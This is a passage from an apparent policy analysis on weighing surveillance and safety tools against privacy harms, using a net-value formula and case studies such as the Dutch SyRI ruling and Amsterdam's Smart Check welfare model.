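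The log can show a pseudonym instead of Ada's name, while someone outside her department keeps the key. This would prevent casual browsing and make it harder to build a ranking of developers. A determined manager could still identify her, because the log also contains the ticket number and the finished code, and both usually lead back to her. The GDPR still treats such data as personal. Logging a team address, as in the customer-service example, hides more but makes it harder to establish who approved a mistake.

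**Agreements with worker representatives.** An agreement can ban employers from using agent logs in appraisals, which none of the technical measures does. The AI Act requires employers only to inform workers and their representatives about a high-risk system, not to get their approval. German law also gives works councils a say over technical systems that can monitor staff. British ministers have been consulting on whether to make employers consult staff before introducing monitoring tools, according to TechRadar's *UK government could force bosses to consult employees*. Hodge (2026), in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*, reports growing fears that employers are too quick to mine workers' personal information.

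Ravid's meta-analysis offers some support for being open with workers about monitoring. Workers who understood how their employer monitored them and how it would use the data were more satisfied and felt more fairly treated than those who got little explanation.

The hardest clause to write in an agreement on these logs covers misconduct that the employer discovers by accident. An engineer investigating an agent's failure may find that an employee pasted customers' medical records into a prompt. Few employers would agree to ignore that, but a ban on using the logs for appraisals would do little to protect workers if every minor lapse could lead to a warning. The agreement could allow the employer to act only on serious misconduct, and require a worker representative to be present when anyone links the log to a name.

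## Methods for weighing a safeguard against its hazards

An employer that keeps detailed logs of its AI agents may need them only once in several years, but its staff lose some privacy every day. Every safety tool has an uncertain benefit and harms of this kind, and a short calculation can show which figures matter most.

### A formula for net value

Suppose that a tool monitors N people. B is the gain from a correct flag, C is the harm from a false one, and k is the privacy cost to each person monitored, including those the tool never flags. Then:

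net value = N × [base rate × sensitivity × B − (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate × C − k]

Suppose again that a platform has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are dangerous, and that a tool catches 90% of the dangerous users. Let B be 1,000, C be 5 and k be 0.05. These values are invented and their unit is arbitrary, but their ratios mean that catching one dangerous user does as much good as 200 false flags do harm, and that one false flag is as bad as monitoring 100 people.

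| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from 90 correct flags | +90,000 | +90,000 |
| Harm from false flags | −49,995 | −5,000 |
| Privacy cost | −50,000 | −50,000 |
| Net value (approx.) | −10,000 | +35,000 |

The tool breaks even at a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. Below that, the privacy harm matters more than the errors. At 0.1%, doubling C lowers the net value only to about 30,000, while doubling k lowers it to about −15,000. Even a tool that never made a mistake would be worth nothing if k were 0.1. k is also the hardest value to measure, and it should include the risk that someone steals or misuses the data later.

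Monitoring fewer people can help as much as using a better tool. Suppose half of the dangerous users belong to a group of 100,000, and the platform monitors only that group with the less accurate tool. It catches 45 dangerous users instead of 90, but the false flags and the privacy harm each fall to about 5,000. The net value is again about +35,000. But the harmless members of the group bear the whole burden, which is hard to defend if they have little in common except living in a poor neighbourhood.

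To reflect the necessity test, the formula also has to count only what the tool adds to existing measures. If user reports would have caught 60 of the 90 dangerous users anyway, the more accurate tool adds only 30 correct flags, and its net value falls from +35,000 to −25,000.

### When to act on a flag

Let q be the probability that a flagged person is dangerous. Acting on the flag brings an average gain of q × B and an average harm of (1 − q) × C. It is worth acting if the gain is larger, which means:

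q > C ÷ (B + C)

With B at 1,000 and C at 5, the threshold is about 0.5%. The less accurate tool's flags are correct 0.9% of the time, so staff should act on them, although the platform would have done better not to use the tool. Both results hold because the harm to privacy has already occurred by the time a flag appears. This may be one reason monitoring tends to expand. Once a company has the data, the benefit of each new use only has to outweigh the harm added by that use.

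The threshold depends on the response, because a milder one does less harm to innocent people. The values below are again invented.

| Response | Gain if the user is dangerous | Harm if not | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the milder response above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | 50 | 0.05 | 0.1% | – |
| Staff review the account | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Send the police | 1,500 | 500 | 25% | 50% |

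A flag that is correct 0.9% of the time therefore justifies a review but falls far short of justifying a police visit. The last column matters because a response can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than another response. At a probability of 40%, for example, sending the police is better than ignoring the flag, but a review is better than either.

A review also changes the probability. After reviewers in Baltimore County saw that the AI gun detector had flagged a crisp packet, the probability of a gun was close to zero, so no plausible values of B and C would have justified sending armed officers.

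### The objection that rights can't be added up

Under the formula, a tool that ruined one innocent person's life would pass if enough other people gained a little from it. The formula also gives the same result whether the false flags fall evenly on everyone or all on one ethnic minority. Someone who believes people have rights against such treatment will object to the method itself, not just to the values of B, C and k.

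The usual reply, that courts weigh rights too, answers only part of the objection. Wünschelbaum, in *Without Prejudice to What?*, explains that the EU's Court of Justice balances data protection against other rights, such as freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. But under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on data protection must also have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right, so a measure that destroys that essence fails however large its benefits are.

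The formula is therefore better at ruling tools out than at approving them. If a tool has a negative net value even by its defenders' figures, it can hardly be proportionate. If the result is positive, assessors still have to ask who bears the harm and whether those people can contest a flag.

### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

A Dutch court weighed a safeguard against its hazards in a case about SyRI, a system the government used to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. SyRI linked files from bodies such as the tax authority, the benefits agencies and city governments. It gave people points for each risk indicator they matched, and a score above a cut-off was a potential hit. After analysts had checked the hits, the ministry issued "risk reports" on people it considered worth investigating. Several civil-society groups sued, and a trade union joined them.

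The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) applies Article 8 of the convention, the right to respect for private life. The government won the early steps of the analysis. Nobody disputed that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, and the court accepted that the need was pressing because welfare fraud amounted to between half a billion and one billion euros. The groups challenging SyRI argued that its projects had produced no results, but the court held that the state did not have to prove effectiveness beforehand. The court also rejected their argument that stricter checks on new applications would be enough, because they offered too few facts to support it.

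The government lost on the fair balance, for several connected reasons:

- The risk model, its indicators and the data used in each project were secret, so the court could not check how the system reached a result or whether anyone had validated it.
- The law did not require the government to tell people that it had processed their data or issued a risk report on them. A report could stay in the register for two years, and it was hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against it.
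- The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the system could have linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. Nobody outside could tell whether the safeguards prevented this.
- The participating bodies judged for themselves whether they needed the data, with no independent review beforehand. The government had also not made an impact assessment for each project, though there had been only five under the new law.

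The analysts' check for false positives did not save the system, because the way they made the final selection was also secret.

The court removed the legal basis for SyRI because the law offered too few safeguards. It did not hold that risk profiles are always unlawful, and it refused to order the government to publish its models. In terms of the formula, the government had shown that the total amount of fraud was large, but had not given anyone the means to estimate the false-positive rate or to see who bore the errors.

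The European Commission's evaluation of CSAM scanning did not count missing data against the scanners, whereas the Hague District Court counted a lack of insight into a tool against the body that wanted to use it. The court's approach seems better because the body that runs a tool is usually the only one that can produce data about it.

### The European guidance on voluntary detection

SyRI was a government system with its own law, whereas online platforms often search for illegal content without any law requiring it. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) encourages this, since platforms do not lose their protection from liability merely because they search in good faith. The article doesn't specify how much personal data they may process when they search.

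The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) dealt with this question in the same guidelines that cover age checks. In the consultation draft, the EDPB (2025) suggests that platforms rely on their "legitimate interests" under the GDPR, the most suitable legal basis for a search that no law demands. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this legal basis, which it finalised in November, set three conditions, and a company must assess and document all of them before it starts:

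1. The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. Protecting users from illegal content easily qualifies.
2. The processing passes the necessity test.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override the company's interest. This depends partly on whether they would expect the processing and whether they are children.

In its draft, the EDPB warns that pattern recognition tends to have rather high error rates, and that on a very large platform even a low rate can produce many errors. Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily make a decision exempt from Article 22 of the GDPR. If the reviewer "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation when deciding whether to remove something, the decision still counts as solely automated and the article applies, so a platform can't avoid it by having someone simply confirm what the software recommends.

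Businesses and business associations sent 18 of the 33 responses to the consultation. Some respondents objected to applying Article 22 to automatic removals, and non-governmental organisations wanted clear limits on surveillance technologies. According to the EDPB's report on the consultation (2026), the final text acknowledges that detecting illegal content often requires personal data, whereas the draft had said platforms should avoid processing any "insofar as possible". The final text also recognises content moderation as a substantial public interest, which should make automatic removals easier to defend.

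The guidance has two limits that matter for other safety tools. First, companies can't rely on it to scan private messages, because the GDPR's legal bases are not available where the ePrivacy Directive has its own rules, as Wünschelbaum explains. Second, the draft cites a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a private company generally has no legitimate interest of its own in sharing data with the police to prevent crime. A legal duty can justify such sharing, and the EDPB says its other guidelines describe cases in which a company may still rely on its own interest. An AI company that voluntarily reports European users to the police would need to fit one of those cases or find another legal basis.

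### Amsterdam's test of Smart Check

Amsterdam measured how a tool performs, which neither the court nor the EDPB did. The tool was a model called Smart Check that looked for mistakes and possible fraud in welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes it.

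Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or turn up at the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to do the screening so that fewer people would be investigated and more real errors found among them. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

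The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could also pick up the investigators' prejudices.

**Four measures of fairness.** The city had to decide what equal treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

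| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those with nothing to investigate who were flagged anyway (the false-positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When such rates differ between groups, equalising one measure generally makes another less equal. The rates may also be biased, because they depend on how staff labelled the cases.

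Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. In a test on past applications, which had no consequences for the applicants, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

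The data scientists then gave less weight in training to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made errors, and more weight to cases in which their applications were sound. The gap almost disappeared. In *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry on the model, Amsterdam said that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the city's existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than a member of staff.

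In a 2023 pilot, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, was no better at picking the right ones, and was now biased in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. The city official in charge of social affairs stopped the project in November 2023. It had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

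Smart Check probably flagged too many applications because its scores overstated the probability that an application was worth investigating. It flagged any application with a score above 0.56. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% is roughly the true share and the training data were split evenly, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of only about 9%, rather than 56%. A rule to act above a certain probability is useless if the software's scores aren't probabilities for the population it monitors. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

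The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. As an invented example, suppose the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men from groups of equal size. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in five. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said that the city couldn't definitely say "this is not discriminating". He wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing.

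Critics thought that Amsterdam should never have run the pilot. The city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had argued in 2022 that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The digital-rights advocate Hans de Zwart said that the city had used every recommended tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

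Others regretted that Amsterdam returned to its caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision "a bit like no decision". He has a point, because a fair comparison has to include the errors of whatever replaces the tool. But Smart Check had not even been more accurate than the caseworkers, so the city had no good reason to put applicants through a longer trial.

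### Impact assessments

Like the AI Act, the GDPR requires some organisations to assess a system's risks before using it. The EDPB expects voluntary detection by platforms to need such an assessment in many cases.

The evidence that these assessments prevent harm is weak. Amsterdam completed a data-protection assessment, a human-rights assessment and several others for Smart Check, and none predicted the results of the pilot. An organisation can also ignore warnings. The Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers tested an algorithm called GeoMatch to decide where refugees should live. According to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, a report warned that some variables clearly related to ethnicity and created "a high risk of discrimination", but the pilot went ahead.

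Assessments may still stop some bad projects early, which would leave little public trace. They can also improve a design if the people affected take part. After meetings with the Participation Council, Amsterdam used fewer variables and removed age. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on a study of benefit recipients that recommends such participation. Participation would also help with the formula, because the people who face false flags know more about C than the officials who issue them.

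### Pilots with stopping rules

Smart Check is good evidence that pilots are useful. The model passed its tests on past data but failed within months on real applications, before the city had used it on most applicants. The city had also said beforehand that the model had to treat applicants without bias and outperform caseworkers, which made the result much harder to explain away.

A stronger design would state in advance how large a gap between groups would end the pilot and how many cases are needed to detect it. It would also run the existing process alongside the tool and compare the results. The two accounts of Smart Check differ on whether this happened. According to the Pulitzer Center's version, a human reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the old screening entirely, so the city could no longer compare the two.

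Pilots can themselves do harm. The applicants whom Smart Check wrongly flagged in 2023 faced real investigations. A silent trial, in which nobody acts on the software's flags, avoids this harm, but the software still processes everyone's data.

Researchers have proposed similar tests for CSAM scanning. In *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Internet Policy Review, September 2026), Wilde argues that the EU should require a credible validation plan before anyone uses software to detect new abuse images, and should regulate hash matching of known images separately.

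### Published error rates

Published error rates help most when an independent body measures every product in the same way. For example, tests by NIST, the American standards institute, let a website compare age-estimation algorithms before choosing one. Companies' own figures are less useful. The DSA requires platforms to disclose possible error rates for automated moderation, but when companies that scan for CSAM had a similar duty, each counted something different.

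A scanner's error rate can be measured well and still leave out harm to innocent people. Wilde reports that in 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people reported had done nothing wrong. Hijackers had taken over their social media accounts and posted abuse material. The scanners had identified the material correctly, so none of these flags would count as errors. A useful error rate has to be based on whether the accused person is found to have done anything wrong.

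### Independent audits

Audits have the clearest record of finding what developers missed. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often. According to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, the journalists spent two years seeking the training data, model file and code. They found bias against women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers, and the city eventually suspended the system.

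In Amsterdam, privacy law prevented the city from giving journalists data on individual applicants. The journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, as far as it knows, this had not been done before. The audit showed that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag parents, which the city hadn't tested for, and that correcting the bias against migrants had made this worse.

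The method depends on trust, because the auditors can't confirm that the totals are genuine. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. Still, the method lets outsiders check a tool without invading the privacy of the people in its data, which is often claimed to be impossible. AI companies could let auditors test their age prediction or their detection of violent users in the same way.

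One audit before launch isn't enough. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts points out that discrimination can only really be established after it has occurred. Smart Check's bias changed direction between the test and the pilot, so a certificate from the first test would have been wrong within months.

### Appeals

Appeals correct mistakes, but how many depends on the process. A notice that invites a reply, like the ones California's bar examinees received, reaches everyone accused, whereas an appeal form like Meta's helps only those who find it and are not afraid to use it.

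People can't appeal against a flag they don't know about, which was one of the court's main criticisms of SyRI. If the first consequence of a flag is an arrest, an appeal comes after the harm. Appeals can also create new risks. For example, an attacker gained access to passports that Discord users had sent in to correct their age. Appeals therefore reduce C for some people but are a poor substitute for a lower false-positive rate.

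### Expiry dates

If a law permitting a tool expires, its supporters have to win a new vote, which can change the rules. For example, the European Parliament excluded end-to-end encrypted messages when it revived the EU's lapsed exemption for CSAM scanning, by 314 votes to 276 according to Stegmüller's *Chatkontrolle*.

The vote did not depend on better evidence, however, since the companies' error figures were still not comparable. An expiry date would be more useful if the law also made renewal conditional on specific figures, such as error rates for each scanning technique and the number of children identified through reports. Companies that want to keep scanning would then have a strong reason to collect those figures.
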